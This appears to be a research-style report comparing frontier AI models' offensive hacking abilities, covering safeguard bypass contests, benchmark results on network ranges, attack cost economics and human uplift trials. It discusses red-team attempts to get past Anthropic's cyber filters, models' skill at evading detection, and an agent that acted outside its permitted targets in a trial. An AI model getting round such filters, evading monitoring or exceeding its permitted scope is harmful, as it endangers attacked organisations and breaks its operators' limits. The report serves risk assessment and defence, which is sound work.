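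The formula assumes that the filter is no more likely to miss runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed. It also treats each flagged run as if Opus 4.8 had done all of it, but the filter took an average of 27 turns to fire, out of a possible 300, so Fable 5 would already have done some of the work. When Anthropic set the filter to block requests without a fallback, Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber tests.

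All those figures come from tests in which nobody was trying to evade the filter. Against deliberate attempts, the published results are good but less complete:

| Who tested | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Short offensive tasks, mostly simple | 5% completed with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8, 73% with Opus 4.7 |
| Public contest, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Two single-task bypasses, none that worked across tasks |
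| Private contest, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No successful bypass |
| AISI, a few days | Fable 5 | Answers to single questions within hours; some multi-step work later, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, about 74 hours | Fable 5.1 | No working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |

AISI's result is the most important qualification, but its testing was unfinished when Anthropic published the result, and AISI warned that the time it had spent was not a measure of how strong the safeguards were. Contest participants couldn't automate their attempts through the API, as some real attackers could. Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous effort by top experts, and says it would update them quickly if a general bypass became public. Fable 5's effective cyber capability is therefore close to Opus 4.8's for ordinary users and uncertain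 for skilled, persistent ones.

Anthropic has been giving more people access to the restricted tier. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that security companies would build Mythos 5 into their products. Anthropic reasons that a customer who receives only a patch or an alert has much less chance to steer the model towards an attack. By September, all of Anthropic's Enterprise customers could use a code-scanning service that ran on Mythos 5.1. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial security work can now apply for direct access to Mythos.

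## How large were the steps from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra?

GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it succeeded after about two months. On Irregular's two broadest tests, its odds of success were three and a half to four times as high. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and carried out the same simulated attack as GPT-6 Astra in less than half the time, for less than half the money. It is harder to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra can do anything GPT-6 Astra can't, because both models passed AISI's hardest test every time.

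GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, was OpenAI's strongest hacking model until GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so comparing the two measures a generation. OpenAI has since released newer Sol models, and on 5 November it introduced a specialised security model, described in *GPT-6 Cyber*. Astra is now OpenAI's top line and Sol a cheaper one, so the names can look like tiers of the same generation. From here on, "Sol" without a number means GPT-5.6 Sol.

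### Real systems with no planted flaw

Irregular designed FrontierCyber to avoid relying on planted or already published flaws. Each challenge gives the model a real product, such as an up-to-date phone, a database or a router, and a goal such as reading a protected file. The model gets no hint about where to look. A hidden value that appears only when the model reaches the goal proves that it succeeded. (Some challenges use older software with known flaws, so a success doesn't always involve a zero-day.)

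Nobody knows the solution in advance, so Irregular has to predict how difficult each challenge will be. It considers, for example, how closely experts have already examined the code and how many protections an attacker would have to defeat. It then sorts the challenges into four bands, from Easy to Elite.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same 226 challenges, on CyScenarioBench, and on a set of short, single-skill tasks. The last column shows Astra's odds of success divided by Sol's.

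| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Factor in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 15% (34) | 38% (86) | 3.5 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 10 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | None |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Short tasks, network attacks | 94% | 100% | At the maximum |
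| Short tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | At the maximum |
| Short tasks, evading detection | 51% | 52% | 1.0 |

For comparison, on AISI's 4.7-month trend, the odds of success would rise by a factor of only about 1.3 in two months, assuming the same illustrative slope as in the earlier time-horizon examples.

Real products change, so a challenge can become easier between test dates, for instance because someone has published a flaw. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and 15% on the later version. Astra's score is 3.5 times Sol's later score, but 5.8 times its earlier one.

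That earlier evaluation also compared Sol with GPT-5.5, and Irregular judged Sol only slightly stronger. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that Sol found, and each success cost about the same or slightly more with Sol. Astra, by contrast, found and exploited several zero-days that Sol missed, and Irregular estimated its cost per success at roughly a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

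Progress on CyScenarioBench has been uneven across OpenAI's releases. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9% of attempts, GPT-5.5 in 26%, Sol in 27% or 28% depending on the test round, and Astra in 59%. The odds of success rose by factors of about 3.6, 1.1 and 3.9. These factors are approximate because Irregular reduced the number of scenarios from 11 to 10 during this series of tests, but the middle step was clearly much smaller than the other two.

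### Why there is no single gap

The size of the step from Sol to Astra depends on the choice of tasks. Testers would measure a tenfold rise in the odds of success on Easy challenges but no improvement on evasion tasks.

The models don't seem to have improved since April at evasion, which means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools. GPT-5.5 scored 54%. Sol scored 56% in its first evaluation and 51% in its second, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise. Astra scored 52%, which is between Sol's two scores.

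A weak skill can hold back a whole attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack requires the model to complete a CyScenarioBench scenario and also to escape detection three separate times, with the success rates in the table. If the steps are independent, the overall chances are:

Sol: 0.27 × 0.51³ ≈ 3.6%

Astra: 0.59 × 0.52³ ≈ 8.3%

When attacks must also evade detection, Astra is still more than twice as likely to succeed, but its lead shrinks from 32 percentage points to fewer than five. The 32-point lead may be the relevant one for an attacker who doesn't mind getting caught.

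Irregular's predictions of difficulty are at best a rough guide to how hard the challenges are for these models. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. The Elite result is also weak evidence, because there were only seven Elite challenges. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about a fifth of the time.

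### Why OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and saturated the benchmark even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI doubted that the score reflected skill alone.

Sol has two reported scores on this test, 73.5% and 78.5%. The difference appears to come from a change in scoring, not in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company has adjusted the metric since Sol's own system card, to match the public leaderboard more closely, and updated the infrastructure that runs the test. Together these changes raised scores slightly. OpenAI doesn't describe the old metric in detail. Under the current one, a model that runs arbitrary code gets full credit for a flaw even if it skipped some of the 16 capabilities along the way, which could account for some of the increase. The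 78.5% score is the one to compare with Astra's 100%.

OpenAI gives each model five attempts at each flaw and combines what they achieve, so neither figure is a simple success rate. Under this rule, a model that ran arbitrary code in only 56% of attempts at each flaw would have an even chance of a perfect score. Astra's 100% therefore shows that it can exploit all the flaws, but is much weaker evidence of how reliably it does so.

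The other problem was contamination, meaning that the model may have seen published answers during training. OpenAI describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different historical flaw in the same engine, and succeeded by exploiting that one instead. Such recall is useful to an attacker whose target hasn't installed old fixes, but it doesn't show that the model could exploit a flaw nobody has written about.

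To avoid contamination, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 high-severity flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, so Astra's odds of success were 11 times Sol's. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Sol's score is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which real customers wouldn't face. Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which reduces the ratio to about 5.

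The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the new test also differs in other ways. It gives no credit for partial progress, it includes official Chrome releases as targets, and some of its flaws may not permit arbitrary code execution. All three published scores are also consistent with counts out of 200 separate attempts (78, 11 and 23 successes). If that is how they were calculated, the new score is a rate per attempt instead of a best of five. With only 20 flaws, one flaw can change the score by up to five percentage points. The test will also become outdated quickly, since the next models may have been trained on text about these flaws.

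OpenAI's other tests give a wide range of answers:

| OpenAI's test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Factor in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding 183 known flaws in two JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting 869 known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| Rebuilt ExploitBench | Exploiting 20 recent flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.9 |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what compiled programs do, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |
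| Sandbox Bench | Breaking 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 17.5 |

The gap is small on the two tests that use older public flaws and much larger on the other three. Of those three, SRE-Bench uses privately written programs, and all but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days. Sol may also benefit from recalling the public flaws, which would raise its score and hide part of the difference. If so, contamination made this step look smaller, whereas the usual concern is that it inflates the newer model's score.

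Other explanations could account for part of the pattern. If the highest achievable score on ExploitGym is about 65%, in line with its creators' estimate, the factor on that test rises from 1.7 to 2.1. SEC-bench Pro tests discovery, and earlier model comparisons also found smaller gaps in discovery than in exploit development. OpenAI built at least two of the harder tests, one of them after seeing Astra's results. Irregular's private tests avoid that problem, and their factors of 3.5 and 3.9 fall in the middle of the range. A factor of about four is a reasonable summary for tasks that neither model has seen, except for evasion.

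### Zero Energy

The result was more dramatic on AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved. The range simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger security controls and no deliberate route to compromise, unlike The Last Ones, where AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find.

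*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI expected the network to stay difficult for some time, but two of the first three models it tested solved it.

| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
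|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | Never solved | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | Never solved | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. The widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run and are not typical.

Within the effort that AISI allowed, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs. Because the observed success rates were 0% and 100%, they can only give a minimum size for the gap. GPT-6 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 76%. If Sol also had about a dozen attempts, its true rate could be as high as 22%. Even with these cautious figures, GPT-6 Astra's odds of success would be at least 11 times Sol's.

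That is well above the factor of four on the other tests, but scoring a range on full completion magnifies small differences in reliability at each step. AISI also thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its failures therefore don't prove that it lacked the necessary skills.

Both Astra models did work in a way AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They treated the network as an open research problem, forming and testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools. This would help explain how they succeeded without a planted route, since recognising a familiar weakness was no longer enough.

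From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the median run became 2.8 times as fast and its cost fell by a factor of 2.6. Both models cost about $10 or $11 per hour, so nearly all of the saving came from finishing sooner. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for roughly 59 such attacks instead of 23. Faster attacks also leave defenders less time to respond. A company that takes a day to investigate an alarm might interrupt a 43-hour attack, but a 15-hour one would already be over.

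GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that Sol couldn't, and it was also much cheaper on the tasks both could do. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but the Zero Energy range can't measure the difference, because both models saturated it the first time AISI used it. OpenAI's own evaluations rank the GPT-6.2 models as its most capable for cybersecurity, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

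A configuration mistake limits what the test implies about real networks. It gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The results are therefore poor evidence about breaking in from outside, but better evidence about the gap between models, since Sol failed even with the easier start. AISI intends to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately in the next version.

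It matters more that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding. Evading detection is the one skill in which Irregular found no improvement from Sol to Astra, and Zero Energy hardly tested it. On a closely monitored network, the step from Sol to Astra could be considerably smaller.

The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that predates the public release. It describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, but ordinary customers get much less help. At launch, GPT-6 Astra refused advanced requests such as writing a demonstration exploit, and OpenAI planned looser limits only for users approved through its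 Daybreak programme.

### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs, has two levels for hacking ability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI has treated models as High since February 2026, and Sol was at that level.

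The "Critical" level requires more independence and harder targets. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- **Zero-days:** it can find and build working zero-day exploits, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help.
- **New attacks:** given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

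GPT-5.6 Sol had already found zero-days in current phones and in a widely used database system, but finding zero-days is not enough to reach the threshold. Irregular judged Sol to be weak against hardened targets, meaning systems with strong layers of protection.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work with the model unless the work met stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

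The main new evidence came from long, unaided attempts on real software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code, standard tools and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. Experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. GPT-5.5 had produced no complete exploit in similar multi-day attempts that spring. OpenAI gives no result for Sol under these conditions, so the size of the step from Sol to Astra on hardened targets is unknown.

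Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI ran many copies of Astra for up to 41 hours on a few chosen targets, while Irregular spread its testing across a large suite. "Hardened" also has no agreed definition. Irregular's browser challenge, like Anthropic's Firefox test, left out the sandbox.

The published evidence for the zero-day condition is suggestive but thin, since the system card describes one browser and one operating system, and the condition requires "many" systems. The case for the new-attacks condition became stronger in December. AISI concluded that Zero Energy supports OpenAI's rating, because the Astra models needed only a high-level goal to plan and complete a new attack on a hardened network. The accidental foothold weakens that conclusion somewhat, because the models didn't have to get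 inside the network first.

The Critical label doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just below the threshold or far below it. The label also can't measure later increases in capability, because Critical is the top level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical. OpenAI's cheaper line had reached that level eleven weeks after the company released its first Critical model.

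## Can an older model match a newer one if more is spent on it?

Spending more on an older model can partly make up the difference between it and a newer one. On AISI's self-contained hacking tasks, giving an older model 20 times as many tokens improved it about as much as a year of new releases did at a fixed token budget. But newer models also improve with a larger budget, usually by more, and older models failed some tasks at every budget testers tried.

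Withholding the newest model prevents some attacks altogether if attackers can't match it by spending more on an older one. If they can, it only makes their attacks more expensive. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effect depends on what the attacker wants. High running costs hinder an attacker who needs to run a model on a huge scale, but one who needs high performance on only a few tasks can pay for it, so more models become good enough to misuse. However, the research Ord cites also found that gains often levelled off once spending had risen by a few factors of ten.

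### What a larger budget buys

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

success rate = s + b × log₂(T / T₀)

Here s is the success rate at a starting budget T₀, T is the larger budget, and b is the gain per doubling. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, each worth about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The early doublings are cheap, since a run with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60.

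The table compares AISI's July estimates of the 80% time horizon for an older model with a large budget and for the frontier with a small one.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model, behind the frontier | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The frontier in July 2026 | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

With the large budget, the weaker model could complete tasks of about 4 hours, twice as long as the frontier model could with the small one. The larger budget increased the weaker model's task length sixfold, which equals about 12 months of progress if task length doubles every 4.7 months. When both models have the large budget, the frontier model's lead grows from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio between their task lengths barely changes, from 3 to 3.5. The frontier model's task length with the large budget, 14 hours, is beyond the longest task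 in the suite.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper that compares ten models on 71 CTF tasks, gives stronger evidence that the gap widens. Models released later generally gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. The rank correlation between release date and gain was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every later model gained more than every earlier one.

The paper also estimates what improved between the oldest of the ten, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. For a task of average difficulty, the chance that a model could solve it in at least two of five attempts rose by about 49 percentage points. On tasks that a model could solve, the success rate rose by about 22 points and the number of output tokens needed fell to about a quarter. Spending more on the older model can make up for its lower reliability and less efficient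 use of tokens, but it can make up for the tasks the model couldn't solve only if the model would eventually solve them with more than 50 million tokens or more than five attempts.

### Larger budgets on a simulated network

Long attacks take many tokens whichever model carries them out. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the minimum number of tokens any model needed rose almost in proportion to the time a human would take. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

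Folkerts and colleagues introduced that range in a March 2026 paper by AISI and Irregular. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that differences between leading models often became clearer at high compute budgets. AISI's April results cover nine models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. It ran seven of them with up to 100 million tokens, and the two oldest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with only 10 million. Models progressed further as they used more tokens, up to those limits. At 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview was six steps ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on average.

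The later paper looked at whether five of these models were still improving at the 100-million-token limit. It counted a model as levelled off if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 percentage points to its progress. GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but only after completing most of the attack.

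The gap doesn't have to keep widening, because an older model that is still improving can start to catch up once the newest model has little left to gain on a test. With a larger budget, Opus 4.6 might have started to catch up, but Sonnet 4.5 probably would not have.

### Tasks the older model sometimes solves

If a model succeeds at a task some of the time, an attacker can simply try again. With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

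chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an older model succeeds on 10% of its attempts. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65% after ten attempts and about 90% after 22. An attacker who can make ten attempts with the older model is therefore about as likely to succeed as one who makes a single attempt with a newer model that succeeds 65% of the time.

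*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests AI attackers on simulated networks, found that runs by the same system varied widely. Retrying can help only when runs vary, because a model that did the same thing every time would get the same result.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. That is often false, because a model tends to have the same weaknesses on every attempt and will probably fail again at a task it has failed once. Suppose the 10% is an average, with the model succeeding 20% of the time on half the targets and never on the other half. After ten attempts at each target, it will have broken into about 45% of them instead of 65%. After a hundred, it will have broken into 50%, and further attempts won't raise that figure.

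AISI's expert-level CTF tasks show the same effect. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 52% of attempts and solved 71% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. It would have solved nearly 98% if the tasks were all equally hard and the attempts independent. Its successor, GPT-5.5, succeeded in about 71% of single attempts, so five attempts with the older model roughly matched one with the newer. GPT-5.5 solved 90% of the tasks when it also had five attempts, so a gap remained when both models could retry.

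In a real network, a failed attempt may also set off an alarm and lead the defenders to block the attacker or fix the weakness. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that low success rates matter most when attackers can choose among many targets and retry without consequence. A criminal gang scanning the internet for any vulnerable company can do this, but a spy who needs access to one well-monitored ministry cannot.

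### Tasks the older model never solves

If an older model's true success rate is zero, more attempts won't help. Opus 4.7 never ran arbitrary code on ExploitBench, for example, and Opus 4.6 gained nothing from extra hours on ExploitGym.

Extra information may not be enough for an older model to match a newer one either. The news site CyberScoop quotes a report by XBOW, which sells automated security testing, in which GPT-5.5 outperformed an earlier version even though only the earlier version could read the target's source code.

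But a run of failures doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. Opus 4.6 failed to complete The Last Ones in all ten attempts, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy. A finding that a model never succeeds usually covers only the attempts that testers paid for, and a determined attacker might pay for more.

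A small token budget can make models look less capable than they are. About 8% of AISI's tasks were not solved by any tested model until AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

### What each success costs

Irregular suggests comparing models by expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If every attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, then:

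cost per success = c / p

A newer model that costs five times as much per attempt is cheaper per success only if it succeeds more than five times as often.

The cost per success also depends on the budget. AISI and Irregular found that it is high at very small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more money goes into runs the model has already spoiled.

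Most published comparisons between generations cover OpenAI's models, including one in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*:

| Older and newer model | Tester | Cost per success with the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Irregular | Lower |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular | Similar or slightly higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | About a third, at equal token prices |
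| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI, on Zero Energy | About 40% |

An attacker limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would pay about three times as much per success as one with GPT-6 Astra. That might deter someone running thousands of low-value attacks, but probably not someone after a single valuable target. The averages behind this comparison cover only the challenges each model can solve, so they leave out any that GPT-5.6 Sol never solves, where no amount of spending would produce a success.

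Anthropic's restricted models are harder to judge because they cost much more to run. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, which describes XBOW's early tests of Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic planned to charge five times the price of an Opus model. A full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so the same number of tokens would cost about $425 with Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, or about $710 per success. Opus 4.6 would match that price if it succeeded just 12% of the time, and a model with that success rate would fail ten times in a row about 28% of the time. AISI's ten attempts therefore can't rule out that Opus 4.6 costs no more per success. (Successful runs can end early, which makes Mythos Preview somewhat cheaper than this estimate.)

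The same calculation favours Mythos Preview more clearly on ExploitBench. It exploited 18 flaws in 123 runs averaging $204 per run, or about $1,400 per flaw. Opus 4.7 cost $30 per run, so it would need to succeed about once every 46 runs to match that. It failed all 123 of its runs, which would have had only a 7% chance of happening if it succeeded that often and the flaws were equally hard.

XBOW tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on known flaws in open-source web applications. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both could read the source code. Giving Opus 4.6 a second attempt could have a similar effect. If the attempts were independent, the second would find the same share of the remaining flaws as the first found of all of them. So if Opus 4.6 found at least 42% of the flaws on its first attempt without the source code, two attempts would do at least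 as well as one by Mythos Preview, which costs five times as much per token. But the attempts would probably not be independent, and Mythos Preview also needed fewer tokens to find a flaw.

After adjusting for estimated running costs, Ziegler concluded that running GPT-5.5 for as long as the job needed was often a better option than using Mythos Preview briefly, and could be more accurate for less money. Ziegler gives no dollar figures for this comparison. The two models came out in the same month, so the result shows that a cheaper model given more time can sometimes replace a more expensive one, but it doesn't show that extra spending lets an older model match a newer one.

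XBOW has a commercial interest in this result. It sells a service that combines several models with its own tools, and that service is easier to sell if no single model is best for everything. But XBOW also called Mythos Preview a major advance and reported results in the model's favour, so its conclusion about cost doesn't look like a blanket dismissal of the model.

Defenders can also spend more. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes Drew Breunig's argument that if Mythos keeps finding exploits for as long as someone pays, defenders must "spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them". Extra spending helps most with finding and fixing flaws before an attack. *Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 paper on the cost of security agents, found that investigating attacks already under way depends more on disciplined use of tools and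 monitoring data than on how much reasoning a defender pays for.

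## Do higher test scores mean more harm from real attackers?

Higher scores make more harm possible, but how much more depends on conditions the tests mostly leave out. After scores jumped sharply in spring and summer 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates. Yet attacks had not risen comparably by late September, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), an article on the news site The Record. AI-assisted attacks increased that autumn, but the UK's NCSC linked them largely to cheap or illegally resold models, and the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

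### From a score to an attack

An attacker needs a motive, such as profit or spying, and access to a model. The model's safeguards must then fail to stop the work, the operator must be able to direct the model and catch its mistakes, and the target's defenders must fail to react in time. As a rough formula:

successful attacks = attempts × s × m × d

Here, s is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, m is the chance that the operator and the model can break in when nobody is defending the target, and d is the chance that defenders don't stop them. Most tests measure only m, and they do so without a human operator.

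In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts, with s at 50%, m at 20% and d at 30%, and succeed 30 times. A new model that doubles m raises the total to 60. If that model also has stricter safeguards that let through only 10% of attempts, the total falls to 12, even though m has doubled. If the targets are so weak that m was already 90%, raising m to 100% increases the total only from 135 to 150.

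A cheaper model can also lead to more attempts, and so more harm, without being able to do anything new, because more victims become worth attacking. A criminal profits only if the money from a successful attack exceeds the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $400 in computing and labour and succeeds one time in ten, a victim has to yield more than $4,000. At $160 per attempt, the threshold drops to $1,600. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, similarly argues that ransomware gangs have limited resources and prefer easy targets with high returns, so lower costs let them attack more targets.

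### Trials with human participants

RAND, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the 157 participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up a whole operation.

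In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. The benefit to novices was greatest on the first questions of each chain, so AI seems to have helped them get started more than it helped with later steps. Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of those who met refusals needed three or more follow-ups.

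A result that isn't statistically significant can still hide a real benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the completion rate from p₁ to p₂, by the usual 5% standard, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If AI raised completion from 40% to 58%, a study would need about 117 people in each group to detect the gain reliably. The RAND study had about 78 in each group, and only some of them were novices, so it could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

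The findings were also soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. In the trial, people working for up to eight hours with the leading chatbots of August 2025 had almost never completed the harder challenges.

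This is the closest thing to evidence of what newer models add for a beginner, but the models were not only newer. They also ran as agents that could act on a computer, whereas the trial's participants had used chatbots. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would separate the two causes. Some of the reported effort may also be too low, because in one case a model saved time and money by building on progress a different model had already made on the target. RAND inferred, without testing new novices, that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible for these challenges, but it is little evidence that a novice could choose a real victim or profit from the attack.

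*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, tested people working with an agent. The researchers put 40 people in 20 pairs, matched mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find an organisation's weaknesses. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other had no AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a simulated network. Experts then graded each weakness a participant demonstrated, from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a system. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own.

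| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had the higher score, which is very unlikely to be chance. The odds of getting into the internal network were about ten times as high with AI.

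The agent's solo result was a poor guide to its value as an assistant. Working alone, it scored higher than the average for the 20 people who used it, but it never got past the internet-facing part of the network, whereas 13 of those people did. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 human interventions. Nearly half steered the agent towards a next step, and the largest share came after the first break-in, when the attacker has to decide where to go next. One run is not much evidence, but it shows how testing only whether an agent can get into the internal network alone can underestimate uplift.

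The best individual score still came from someone without AI. The people without AI also made 11 serious or critical findings that nobody with AI made. In a separate survey of 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 95% had used AI tools for penetration testing in the past year, and 87% of those users had to intervene in the AI's work.

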